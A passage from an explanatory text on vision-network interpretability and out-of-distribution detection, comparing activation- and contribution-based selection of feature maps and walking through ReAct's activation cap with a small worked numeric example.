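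Patterns learned from contributions identified the necessary maps more reliably, and removing fewer of these maps was enough to stop the network from recognising the class. Removing 2% of the maps greatly reduced accuracy on the "black widow" spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the selected maps were kept, the network could recognise little except the chosen class. These effects became much stronger between the sixth and seventh blocks.

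Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing activity with contribution, and contribution did better. But the contribution patterns came only from positive contributions, so the experiment didn't test the maps that lower a score. It also compared them with patterns in the activations across many pictures, rather than with the strongest maps in one picture.

The same approach worked in the vision transformer ViT-B, with tokens treated as positions. Contributions were again more concentrated than activations, and removing units chosen by contribution was again more effective. The effects were weaker than in convolutional networks, and Melander and colleagues say that summing contributions over tokens may not be the best way to summarise a ViT-B unit.

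Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From "Where" to "What"*, choose example pictures for naming a map by using concept relevance propagation to find the pictures in which the map is most relevant to the prediction, instead of those that activate it most. Suppose a map responds to anything round. Plates and clocks may activate it most, while the pictures in which it contributes most to the "mountain bike" score show wheels. The wheel pictures show what the network uses the map for in that class. A researcher who sees only the plates and clocks could wrongly conclude that the map is irrelevant to bicycles.

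### Very strong activations on unfamiliar pictures

All the experiments so far used pictures of the kind the network was trained on. A network also gives confident answers for pictures that belong to none of its classes, and abnormally strong maps are one cause. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the final maps in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet pictures and for unfamiliar ones. Average strength varied much more from map to map for the unfamiliar pictures, and some maps were far stronger than usual.

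Each of those maps adds its strength times its class weight to the score, so a few extreme values can produce a high score for a class that isn't in the picture. ReAct limits this effect by capping every map's strength at a fixed value before the last layer. The researchers choose the cap so that most strengths, for example 90%, fall below it on familiar pictures.

The three-map network from the worked example shows the effect. Its dog weights are 0.1 for fur, 1.0 for ear and −0.5 for whisker, and the cap here is 4.

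| Picture | Fur | Ear | Whisker | Dog score | Dog score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 3.6 |

Without the cap, the unfamiliar pattern gets a much higher dog score than the real dog does. The cap lowers the pattern's score, so a program that rejects pictures with low scores may catch it. In a real network, the cap separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures imperfectly, because familiar pictures also have some strengths above it.

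The rule about strength holds in this example, since the ear map is very strong and adds 10 to the dog score. But the contribution is misleading, because the picture contains no ear. A large contribution explains why the network gave its answer, though it isn't evidence that the answer is right.

Two later methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures choose what to keep by contribution or by strength. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2022) ranks the weights of the last layer by their typical contribution on familiar pictures and computes the score from only the largest ones, which removes much of the noise from the others. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) deletes most of the activations in a late layer, sometimes 90% of them, and keeps the strongest. This is almost the opposite of capping the strongest activations, yet both approaches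 improve detection. Very high strength is therefore not a reliable sign, on its own, that a picture is unfamiliar.
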